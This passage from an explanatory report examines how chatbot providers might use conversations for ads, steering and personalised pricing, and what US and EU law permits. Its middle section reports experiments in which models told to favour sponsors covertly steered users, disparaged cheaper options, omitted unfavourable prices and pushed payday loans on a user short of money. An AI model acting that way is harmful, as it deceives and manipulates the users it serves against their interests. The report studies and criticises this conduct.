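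If users turn personalisation off, OpenAI still shows them ads matched to the current chat. Users on the Free plan can refuse all ads, but they get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. OpenAI does not place ads near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics, or in Temporary Chats. Companies that sell health or financial products may still advertise elsewhere in ChatGPT if OpenAI approves them.

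At the end of August, ChatGPT's ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, or at most about a dollar for each of its more than one billion weekly users. OpenAI has an obvious reason to raise that figure, and one way is to make ads more conversational. In September it began testing Sponsored Agents, described in its *Reimagining advertising with AI*, which let a user who clicks on an ad talk to an agent sponsored by a business. OpenAI's promise of independent answers covers ChatGPT's own replies, but a business would presumably want its agent to sell.

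### Meta's approach, and the providers that promise no ads

Meta uses what people type or say to its assistant, Meta AI, to select posts and ads on services such as Facebook and Instagram. It announced this in October 2025, with a start date of 16 December. In its example, a user who chats about hiking later sees ads for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation for ads, and it left out the EU, the UK and South Korea at first. Users could adjust their general ad settings, but Meta offered no separate way to keep their AI chats out of ad selection.

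A ChatGPT user who sees an ad for flights under an answer about flights can easily guess why it is there, but if the ad appears on Instagram two days later, the user may not connect it with the conversation.

Anthropic has made the absence of ads a selling point, with a commercial that reads "Ads are coming to A.I. But not to Claude" (quoted in CU Boulder's *Prompt response*, 2026). In February 2026 it promised that Claude would show no sponsored links and that advertisers would not influence its answers, but said it would explain its reasons if it ever had to revisit the policy. The AI search company Perplexity, which had experimented with ads, said the same month that it was moving away from them because they could undermine trust in its answers.

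These promises are somewhat credible, because anyone can see whether an ad has appeared, and a company that has mocked its rivals' ads would be embarrassed to introduce its own. But companies do change their minds. In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described advertising as a last resort.

### Does knowing the person make a model more persuasive?

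A profile helps an advertiser decide which product to show. Whether it also helps a model talk someone into buying is less certain.

The best-known evidence that personal details can make a model more persuasive comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 Americans debate social and political questions online against either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, participants' odds of moving towards its side were 81% higher than when they debated a person without the details. Without them, GPT-4 did only slightly better than people, by a margin that chance could explain. Human debaters were no more persuasive when they had the details.

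*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) summarises this result as GPT-4 out-persuading people "by a factor of roughly 1.8×", which makes the effect sound larger than it was. The figure is a ratio of odds. When GPT-4 with personal details and a human debater were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64% of the time, which gives odds of 64 to 36, or about 1.8 to 1.

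Larger studies have found less benefit from personal data. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) showed more than 8,000 people political messages written by GPT-4, and messages tailored to the reader were no more persuasive overall than untailored ones. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. Personalisation changed opinions by less than one percentage point on average. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions by as much as 27%.

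All of these experiments concerned political or social opinions, and most gave the model only a short list of facts or survey answers. A provider with two years of someone's conversations knows far more, including what they bought and regretted, but no public experiment has given a model a history like that. On present evidence, the founder's question about a funeral is valuable mainly for deciding what to sell and when, and much less for tailoring the model's wording.

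### Sponsored recommendations inside the answer

A more troubling arrangement is for the chatbot to promote products within its answers. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this on 2,012 regular e-book readers. Each chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a shopper who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

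| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Shoppers who chose one | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

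The accuracy column shows the average share of the books a shopper named as promoted that were actually promoted. Shoppers who noticed no bias scored zero. When the chatbot was openly persuading, only 22.3% of shoppers reported any bias, but those who did usually named the right books.

Shoppers chose sponsored books more often when the models were instructed to persuade them. Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself. The models tried to persuade shoppers largely by making the alternatives less appealing, either adding warnings to books that weren't sponsored or describing them blandly. These two tactics had the strongest statistical link with a sponsored choice, followed by tying a book to the shopper's stated tastes. The researchers did not vary the tactics independently, so the links don't prove that the tactics caused the choices.

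The labels had less effect than one might hope, but the study doesn't show that they were useless. The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance, but a true fall of about 12 points is also within the margin of error. The researchers recruited the labelled and unlabelled groups a few weeks apart, which slightly weakens the comparison. The low accuracy score with labels is odd, since the answer was on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may have seen the labels without connecting them to bias in the chatbot's advice.

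It is also unclear how much the shoppers lost. They were about as likely as the search users to keep their book when offered a dollar instead, and only about 5% of them switched to the dollar after learning about the sponsorship. People are easily talked into a free novel worth a few dollars, and they might resist more when choosing a mortgage.

In Tang and colleagues' experiment, 179 people used a chatbot that gave ordinary answers, answers with targeted ads, or answers with targeted ads and a disclosure. Even with the disclosure, 49% noticed no ads. People rated the answers with undisclosed ads as more helpful and credible than the ordinary ones, but called the practice manipulative when they learned about the ads. A provider that measured only satisfaction could easily conclude that its users liked hidden advertising.

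Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what 23 models do when a company's interests conflict with a user's. They told each model that it worked for a flight-booking service and should favour sponsors' flights, but did not strictly require it to. The model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at roughly half the price. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

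The models also treated users differently according to how rich they seemed, which the models could guess from details the simulated travellers mentioned. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight to apparently well-off travellers 64.1% of the time and to apparently disadvantaged ones 48.6% of the time. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 74% and 27%. This difference could be seen as considerate, since an extra $700 hurts a poor traveller more, but it also means that a passing remark about one's job can lead to a more expensive recommendation.

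Maier and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the tests on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI ones. The open models made sponsored recommendations in 46.9% of trials and OpenAI's in 53.0%. But in one early version, the sponsored rate appeared to be 4.7% because the model grading the answers ran out of space before giving its verdict. Comparisons of these rates between studies should allow for such errors.

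They also found an easy defence. When the user first asked for a neutral table comparing the options, the sponsored rate fell to 1.0% for the open models and to zero for OpenAI's. The founder could do this before booking any flight. But it works only if the model's data includes the cheaper flight, and a company that wanted to hide that flight could leave it out. People who don't suspect a sponsor are also unlikely to ask for the table.

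A table wouldn't stop a model from promoting harmful products, which is a worse problem. In another test, a user described being short of money while the model had instructions to promote payday lenders, which make small, very expensive loans. Both OpenAI models mentioned such lenders in all 200 trials. The researchers counted keywords, so a warning against payday loans would have counted as promotion. They estimate that this affected fewer than 2% of replies, but they checked only 30, too few to support such a precise figure. Still, because the lenders came up in every trial, a somewhat higher error rate would hardly change the conclusion.

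These experiments show what current models will do if a company tells them to favour sponsors. They do not show that OpenAI or any other large provider secretly gives its chatbot such instructions, which would break OpenAI's promise about answers. A smaller company that builds a shopping assistant on one of these models may not have made that promise.

Competition could help users in principle. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which each provider wants to steer users towards its own preferred choices. If the providers' biases differ enough that each user's interests match some mixture of the providers' interests, competition forces them to serve every user nearly as well as an unbiased provider would. Personalisation helps because a provider that can tailor its answers has to win over each user separately,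 whereas one that must treat everyone alike may withhold useful information because it dislikes what some users would do with it.

The model assumes that users can tell which provider serves them best. The e-book experiment suggests that many can't, at least after a single purchase, and a shopper who doesn't notice the steering has no reason to switch.

### When each buyer gets a different price

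Steering changes what a person buys. With personalised pricing, a seller charges people different amounts for the same thing, according to what it thinks each will pay.

Suppose three buyers value a product at 100, 60 and 30, and that it costs nothing to make. If the seller must charge everyone the same price, it earns the most by charging 60, because two people buy and it earns 120. It would earn only 100 by charging 100, and 90 by charging 30. At 60, the first buyer is 40 better off, the second breaks even, and the third goes without.

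If the seller knows what each person would pay, it charges 100, 60 and 30 and earns 190. All three now get the product, which is the usual argument for personal prices. The total benefit to buyers and seller rises from 160 to 190, but the seller takes all of it. The first buyer loses the 40, and the third gains nothing because the product is worth only the 30 they pay for it.

The example leaves out rival sellers. If a competitor offered everyone an equally good product for 20, nobody would pay more than 20, however much the first seller knew about them. Collina and colleagues cite Thisse and Vives, who showed in 1988 that personal prices can increase competition, because firms compete for each customer separately and push prices down towards cost. Competition protects only buyers who see the rival offer. In Wu and colleagues' tests, some models left out prices when the comparison would have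 looked bad for the sponsor. Qwen 3 Next did so about a quarter of the time.

Conversations would be unusually useful for setting such prices. An airline's website can record that someone has searched for the same flight twice, but that person may also have told a chatbot that the flight is for a funeral on Friday, that they have ruled out the train, and that a relative has offered to pay.

There is less evidence that companies personalise prices than public concern would suggest. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published early findings from a study of what it calls surveillance pricing, based on documents from six companies that sell pricing tools or advice, including Mastercard and McKinsey. The six companies had at least 250 clients in total, such as grocery and clothing shops. Their tools could use a person's location, browsing history and mouse movements to adjust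 prices or change which products the person saw first. In one of the FTC's examples, a shop guesses that a customer is a new parent and puts more expensive baby thermometers at the top of the page.

That example is hypothetical because the staff used invented cases to protect the companies' confidential information. The study is good evidence that the tools exist, but the staff did not establish how many shops used them to charge individuals different prices.

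A study of the grocery service Instacart came closer to measuring actual prices. Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive policy group, had 437 volunteers look up the same groceries from the same shops at the same time, and published the results in December 2025. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest was sometimes 23% above the lowest. Instacart replied that it had varied prices at random and had not used personal data. It ended its price tests later that month.

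The volunteers' results fit that explanation, so they don't establish personalised pricing. However, they show that a large company could charge people different prices for the same groceries without most of them realising. A seller can also use random tests to learn how many customers it loses when it raises a price, which would be useful if it later decided to personalise prices.

The closest case involving an AI provider is Google's Direct Offers feature, announced in January 2026. It lets retailers show a discount to people who seem ready to buy while using Google's AI search. Groundwork's director warned that such tools could lead to surveillance pricing. Google answered that retailers may not show higher prices there than on their own websites. But if a retailer raises its standard price and then gives discounts to selected people, the result can be the same as charging the others more.

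No public evidence shows that any chatbot provider uses what people say in their chats to set prices, either for its own subscriptions or on behalf of a retailer. Such pricing would be hard to detect. The Instacart volunteers could all look up the same box of cereal, but two people who ask a chatbot for a flight have usually told it different things, so it may have good reasons to offer them different flights.

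## What does consumer and data protection law forbid?

A regulator can demand a company's records before bringing a case, which the founders can't do, and it doesn't have to own the idea in dispute. But it needs a rule that the provider has broken. Neither US nor European law specifically forbids a company from using a conversation against the person who had it, so regulators must rely on broader rules about misleading people and handling personal data.

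### Deception and unfairness in US law

The main US rule is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The law firm Spencer Fane traces the test for deception to a 1983 FTC policy statement. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone.

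A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

If a provider promised not to train on the founders' chats and then did, that would be deceptive, because the promise was probably one reason they chose the service. If it had promised nothing, the FTC would have to argue unfairness, and the provider would reply that the founders could have avoided the injury by turning off training. That reply is weaker where clicking thumbs-up cancels the opt-out, because users can hardly avoid what they don't know about.

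A deception case needs much less proof than a claim that someone stole an idea. If xAI advertised, as reported, that users' code would never reach its servers, the traffic cereblab captured could support a deception case even if no model learned from the code.

In January 2024, FTC staff explained how the Act applies to companies that sell access to AI models. A company that promises not to train on customers' data may be liable if it does so, "be it directly or through workarounds", whether it made the promise in a contract or an advertisement. Leaving out a material fact can also be deceptive, so a provider that advertised its opt-out but mentioned the feedback exception only on a hard-to-find help page would risk liability.

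The staff counted small businesses and large firms among the users whose privacy was at stake, so the founders would not be excluded because their work was commercial. The staff also warned that a provider could infer a business customer's size and growth from its API traffic. A provider that appropriated such "competitively significant information" might be using an unfair method of competition, which section 5 bans separately.

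In a second statement, in February 2024, the FTC warned companies against starting to train on consumers' data and telling them only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to the terms (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2024). The FTC had charged Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, over a similar change two decades earlier, according to Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024).

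Anthropic openly announced its 2025 change to training by default, and the change was mostly not retroactive. It is most open to legal challenge over resumed chats, which contain messages people wrote under the old terms. The January statement also calls for "affirmative express consent" when a company puts data to a new use, and it isn't clear that a user gives that by leaving a setting unchanged.

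These statements show how the staff read the law at the time, but they don't bind the courts. Users can't sue under the FTC Act, but most states have similar statutes, many of which let consumers sue.

### What the FTC has done since 2025

The FTC has taken a different approach to AI under President Trump's appointees. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI* reports that the agency removed at least three posts about AI published under its previous chair. One was called "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm", according to Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts*. Removing a post doesn't change the statute, but companies may infer something from it about what the agency intends to pursue.

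In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to report on chatbots that act as companions. It mainly wanted to know how the chatbots affect children, but it also asked how the companies use and share what people reveal in conversations. Such orders gather information and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

In 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the accuracy of AI. Arnold & Porter (2026) explain that it would treat a company as deceptive if it distorts a model's answers to serve undisclosed objectives rather than giving users what they ask for or reasonably expect. The proposal carries out an executive order directed at state AI laws and mainly concerns political bias, but a chatbot that secretly favoured a sponsor's flights would also fit that description. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, objects that the FTC falsely suggests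 companies may deceive consumers by obeying state AI laws, and that this would discourage companies from complying. The comment period ended on 31 July.

The FTC still enforces privacy promises. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group, which it accused of giving users' data, including photos, to a facial-recognition company in breach of OkCupid's own policy. Biometric Update reports that the companies neither admitted nor denied this, and that the settlement imposed no civil penalty. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5. OkCupid had handed over the photos in 2014, so a company that broke the same promise today might reasonably expect enforcement to take years and the resulting order to be mild.

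### Orders to delete a model

The FTC's strongest remedy is algorithmic disgorgement, an order to destroy models built from wrongly obtained data. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. Everalbum had told users that it would apply face recognition only if they turned it on, but this was true only in some places. It had also kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

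A 2023 case over children's voice recordings from Amazon's Alexa ended in a narrower order, which required Amazon to delete certain recordings and barred it from using them to train its algorithms. The OkCupid case also led to deletion, by a company the FTC hadn't accused of anything. Clarifai, which had received OkCupid users' photos, certified in April 2026 that it had deleted them and the facial-recognition models it had trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*.

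Those models did one job, and the disputed data was central to building them. Deleting a large general model is harder to justify. Suppose a provider wrongly trained on half a million tokens of the founders' chats, as part of a ten-trillion-token run that cost $100 million. Deleting the model would destroy the whole investment and take the service away from its other users. A penalty based on the founders' share of the data would be $5. Neither seems a sensible response to one broken promise. If the provider had ignored the opt-outs of a million similar firms, their chats would make up 5% of the data, and deletion would be easier to justify.

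Deleting the model might not remove the method, because providers can train new models on the output of old ones, and a successor could learn the scheduling rule that way. Researchers are developing ways to make a trained model "unlearn" chosen data, but outsiders would find it as hard to confirm that the model had forgotten the chats as to show that it had learned from them. A regulator could more easily order the provider to delete the stored chats and any small model tuned on them, and to keep the chats out of the next training run.

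### Training on chats under the GDPR

A US company may generally use people's data unless it misleads or injures them, or breaks a more specific law. In the EU, the GDPR forbids any use of personal data that lacks one of six lawful bases. To train on users' data, a provider could ask for their consent or claim a "legitimate interest", which doesn't require consent. That interest must be lawful and clearly stated, the provider must need the data to pursue it, and the rights and interests of the people concerned must not override it.

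The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, applied this test to AI in a December 2024 opinion and accepted that legitimate interests can sometimes justify training a model. This depends partly on whether people could reasonably expect the company to use their data this way, and a mention in a privacy policy may not be enough to create that expectation. The company can strengthen its case with safeguards, such as removing identifying details or letting people opt out without giving a reason.

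The Board also concluded that a trained model can contain personal data. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining someone's data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. If a company trained a model unlawfully, an authority can order it to erase the offending data or, if that isn't possible, to delete the model where doing so is proportionate. So European regulators can also order deletion, but they face the same difficulty with large models.

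In Europe, people can object when a company uses their data on the basis of legitimate interests. They must give reasons based on their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. A provider that lets users opt out of training without giving a reason therefore offers more than the law requires. The right to object to direct marketing is absolute, so users can stop a chatbot provider from profiling them to choose ads.

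The GDPR's purpose limitation also bars a provider from using lawfully collected chats for a new purpose that is incompatible with the original one. Compatibility depends on factors such as the link between the two purposes, the context and the consequences for the user. Reading the founders' chats to plan a rival scheduling tool would be hard to reconcile with collecting them to answer questions, or even to improve a model. But the GDPR protects the founders as individuals, not their business. If the provider separates the scheduling rule from anything that could identify them, the rule is no longer personal data and the GDPR doesn't restrict its use.

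### A German ruling and an Italian fine

Courts have hardly tested these rules on private conversations. In the closest case, a German consumer organisation sought an injunction to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. The Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused in May 2025, finding that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative that intruded less. It gave weight to the fact that the posts were already public and that Meta had told users about its plan and let them object.

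The judges made only the preliminary assessment required for an urgent application. Their reasoning also depended on the posts being public, so it gives little support to a provider that trains on private chats. People who post on an open profile know that strangers can read it, but the founders did not expect that when they explained their method to a chatbot.

Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, found that OpenAI had used personal data to train ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis" (ABC News, *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). The Garante fined the company €15 million and told it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media (Lewis Silkin, 2025).

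On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the decision. According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm, the court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. PPC Land reports that the judge found Italy had no jurisdiction over OpenAI. In cross-border cases, the GDPR normally gives the lead to the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment, which for OpenAI is Ireland. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT.

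The ruling therefore did not settle whether the training was lawful. But it removed what Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the only final enforcement action of its kind in Europe. European users have stronger formal rights than Americans do, but no fine remains in force to indicate how much a chatbot provider would pay for ignoring them.

### Unfair terms, and who counts as a consumer

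EU law also protects consumers from some of the terms they accept. Under a 1993 directive, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, including those that let a company change the contract without a valid reason stated in the contract. A European court could therefore question a provider's right to rewrite its terms "at our discretion" or to use feedback "however we choose".

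The founders probably couldn't rely on this, because the directive defines a consumer as someone acting outside their trade, business or profession, and they were writing commercial software. Their individual subscriptions came with the weaker of the provider's two contracts, and the law that might have corrected it doesn't cover them because they used the chatbot for business. Some countries go further than the directive requires. Germany, for example, lets courts review standard terms between businesses, though less strictly than in consumer contracts.

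### Two European proposals

The EU is considering a change that would make training on personal data easier to defend. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which included an article confirming that companies may rely on legitimate interests when they develop or operate AI. The Council, which represents the member states, at first resisted. In April 2026 Agence Europe ran the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. A June draft still left the article out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). On 21 October the Council put it back as Article 88bis.

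noyb, the privacy group led by Max Schrems, calls this "digital expropriation". It argues that the article would make almost any use of personal data for AI lawful, including chats that people typed years ago. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) gives a milder account, in which the article mostly writes down what providers already claim. The text refers to the existing provision on legitimate interests, which contains the balancing test, so noyb may be overstating how much would disappear. But a provider would find it easier to argue that the balance normally favours training if the legislature had singled out AI for approval.

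Article 88bis is still only a negotiating position. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, and that the Council's version keeps the right to object.

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would tighten consumer law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains it article by article. Every trader with an online interface would have to avoid designs likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and regulators might well apply that rule to the settings that control whether AI providers train on users' data. The Act would also ban traders from targeting ads by profiling people they know to be minors, or by using sensitive data such as health information. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover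 for the most widespread violations.

The proposal would ban a personalised price only if it is based on profiling and reasonably likely to cause harm, and the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the buyer is a minor or vulnerable. The founder who asked a chatbot about flights to a funeral might qualify as vulnerable, because elsewhere the proposal describes vulnerability as including a misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgement. The chatbot's provider could hardly deny knowing about the funeral, but an airline that received only a higher estimate of what the founder would pay could say it didn't know. The proposal doesn't oblige traders to find out whether a buyer is vulnerable.

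The Commission's own impact assessment favoured a broader ban on ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the proposed Digital Fairness Act doesn't include one. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open how well the proposal would protect people who deal with AI agents or personalised prices. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply a year after the Act entered into force.

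### State laws on prices and chatbot data

Since November 2025, New York has required businesses to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" when they use an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price. The state attorney general can seek up to $1,000 for each violation. The National Retail Federation argued that the law forced shops to speak against their will, but a federal judge dismissed its challenge. The EU has required similar disclosure since 2022 for goods and services that consumers buy at a distance.

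The notice is of little use to buyers. Those who pay 100, 60 and 30 for the same product all see the same words, so none learns whether the algorithm raised or lowered the price. The notice also doesn't cover steering. If a chatbot persuades someone to buy a more expensive product that costs everyone the same, there is no personalised price to disclose.

A 2025 Utah law bars companies that supply mental health chatbots from selling users' messages or using them to choose or tailor ads. It also bars them from sharing the messages, with some exceptions. Users are protected without having to read or do anything. But the law covers chatbots that people would take for a source of therapy, so it probably does little for someone who confides in a general-purpose one.

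### Does disclosure help?

Much of this law assumes that people who know what a company does with their data can protect themselves, but evidence suggests that few people read the terms they are given. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in a thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those left it too quickly to have read much.

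*The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, by Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, describes an experiment that invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on it, though it should have taken about half an hour to read. The terms of service required users to give up their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students did not mention this when asked about any concerns. Students who want to finish an experiment may be unusually careless, but that concern does not apply to the software shoppers, who were spending their own money.

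Christakis cites a study by Ive and colleagues in which 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks of chatbots.

Shorter notices don't seem to solve the problem. Ben-Shahar and Chilton tested simplified privacy notices, including one designed as a warning label, on people about to answer questions about their sex lives. The simpler notices made little or no difference to what people understood or revealed.

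Disclosure can work when it makes comparison easy. In *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (2011), Tsai, Egelman and colleagues put simple privacy ratings next to shops in search results. People tended to buy from the more protective shops, and some paid slightly more to do so. Those shoppers could compare several sellers of the same product using a rating they understood at a glance. Someone choosing a chatbot has to compare long contracts, and the providers may all train on user data by default.

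A few careful readers can protect everyone else by objecting to a published term, as some HubSpot customers did when it introduced new terms. This is a good reason to keep requiring providers to publish their terms. But careful readers can't protect others this way from a practice that the terms permit in general words, such as using chats to "develop other products", because even they learn only that the provider might do it.

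### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars would make companies responsible for protecting users, rather than rely on users to protect themselves. Jack Balkin of Yale proposed treating certain online companies as "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary must act for another person's benefit, as a lawyer must for a client. Clients tell lawyers their secrets because they need help, and they can't easily check what the lawyer does. The founders are in a similar position with their chatbot. Christakis reports that Jennifer King, who led the study of six developers' policies, told Congress in 2025 that general chatbots have "no fiduciary or professional responsibility" to put users' well-being above their business model.

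Balkin's fiduciaries would owe duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty, though narrower ones than doctors or lawyers owe. They could still earn money from data and show ads, but couldn't win people's trust and then use the data against them. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog went further in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). They would forbid companies from processing data or designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them, and would add more specific rules for particular practices. Under either version, a provider would breach its duties by mining the founders' chats to build a competing tool, whatever its terms allowed, or by recommending the more expensive flight because the airline paid it to.

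Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known case against the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), before Khan ran the FTC. They doubted that a company that depends on advertising could be loyal to the people it profiles when its directors already owe duties to its shareholders. They also feared that the duty would be weak and would distract from reforms to the companies' market power and business models. Balkin answers that shareholders have no right to profits made by breaking the law, so a legal duty to users would come first. That seems right as a matter of law, but it doesn't show that judges would enforce the duty strictly against a company whose whole business depends on the practice in question.

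A duty of loyalty is also hard to apply to chatbots because their users' interests conflict. A lawyer can refuse to act for two rivals, but a chatbot serves the founders and every other scheduling firm at once. A strict duty might forbid the provider to train on the founders' chats without their consent, while a looser one, owed to users in general, might allow it and leave the founders no better protected than they are now. Bills in Congress, such as the Data Care Act, have proposed a duty of loyalty since 2018, but none has become law.

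Users would also need some way to prove a breach of the duty, and older fiduciary law offers one. When a trustee profits from a deal with the person they are supposed to serve, courts often make the trustee show that the deal was fair. If the same rule applied here, the founders would have to show only that the provider had their method and had launched a competing product. The provider would then have to produce records of how it developed that product.

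## What does competition law forbid?

A provider can break competition law by misusing market power, even if it owes its users no duty of loyalty and has kept every promise in its terms. It might exploit its customers, for example by threatening to cut off the founders' access to its model unless they let it train on their scheduling code. Or it might exclude its rivals, for example by giving every planning tool except its own a slower version of the model.

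US law mostly forbids exclusion, while EU law also forbids exploitation by a dominant company. The difference matters to the founders because they lose control of their method while they are still the provider's customers, before the two companies compete.

### Why a US customer has little to sue over

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids companies from monopolising a market or attempting to. It doesn't forbid having a monopoly or charging a monopoly price. A plaintiff has to show that the company won or kept its power by shutting out competitors. To prove an attempt, the plaintiff must show a dangerous probability that the company would succeed, which courts rarely find if it has less than half the market.

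Dinneen and Vagle apply these rules before and after the provider enters a customer's market. Before it enters, it is only a supplier that asks for data as well as money, and US courts would probably let it choose its customers and terms. Its entry then gives the customer a new competitor, which normally increases competition. The founders would have a claim only if the provider came close to monopolising scheduling software for repair firms, and they might have gone out of business by then.

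This argument is mostly right, but Dinneen and Vagle themselves accept that a customer could have a claim if the provider's demands helped it monopolise the market for AI models. Access to data has been part of a monopoly case before. In 2024 a federal judge found that Google had unlawfully kept its monopoly in search by paying to be the default search engine, partly because the deals denied rivals the user data they needed to improve. In 2025 he ordered Google to share some of that data with competitors. But those deals kept users away from other search engines, whereas founders who let one provider train on their chats can still paste the same text into another provider's chatbot. A demand for data therefore doesn't by itself shut out competitors.

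Chegg, an online study service, and Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone*, sued Google in 2025, arguing that it makes websites supply material for its AI answers in return for a place in its search results, a practice lawyers call reciprocal dealing. Google rejects the claims. If courts accept the theory, a provider that traded access to its model for the right to train on customers' data could face a similar suit, though the customer would still have to prove market power and harm to competition.

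If a provider entered the founders' market and also gave them worse service, as in Besanson's model, their complaint would look more like exclusion. But US courts seldom make a company supply its rivals, and a shortage of computing capacity, which Anthropic cited when it cut off Windsurf, would be a plausible defence.

The FTC's power over unfair methods of competition covers some conduct that the Sherman Act doesn't, but customers can't sue under it. California's Unfair Competition Law also covers conduct that might grow into an antitrust violation, but Dinneen and Vagle think its remedies are too weak to deter a large provider.

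### Doesn't a new competitor help buyers?

A provider accused of taking the founders' method would have a good defense if its entry lowered prices. Suppose 5,000 repair firms pay $50 a month for planning software, and the provider's entry cuts the price to $40. Together, the firms would save $600,000 a year and could prove it with their invoices. US antitrust law protects competition, not individual competitors, so the founders' lost sales don't count against that saving. Dinneen and Vagle concede that such gains may be worth the loss of some existing firms.

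The founders could answer that the fear of being copied also does harm. If it prevented even one tool worth $1 million a year to repair firms, they would lose more than they had saved. Courts can consider lost innovation, but the founders would need evidence about a product that nobody built.

However, a provider banned from using customers' data could still enter their markets. It could sell a planning tool to repair firms, as long as it designed the tool without the founders' prompts. The saving to buyers is therefore a strong argument for letting providers enter new markets, but a weaker one for letting them use what customers told them. It supports using the data only if the provider would otherwise have stayed out or built something worse. That is possible, and Madsen and Vellodi's work suggests that a ban on using such data can reduce innovation in some markets. But the provider should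 have to argue that the data itself helped buyers.

### Exploitation under EU law

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids companies from abusing a dominant position, and it lists imposing "unfair trading conditions" as an example of abuse. A customer challenging such conditions doesn't have to show that the company excluded competitors.

In the best-known case of this kind about data, Germany's competition authority ruled in 2019 that Facebook had abused its dominant position by requiring users to let it combine their accounts with data about them from other websites and apps. The authority relied on German law, but in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that a competition authority may consider whether a company broke the GDPR when deciding whether it abused its dominance. Facebook's owner, Meta, gave users more control, and the authority closed the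 case in 2024.

Whether a term is unfair depends partly on whether the company needs it to provide the service. OpenAI evidently doesn't need to train on users' chats to provide its service, because people who opt out can still use it. But the opt-out also makes it harder to argue that OpenAI imposed the term. The claim would be stronger against a provider that withholds a feature from users who refuse training, as Google does when it links training to saved chat history.

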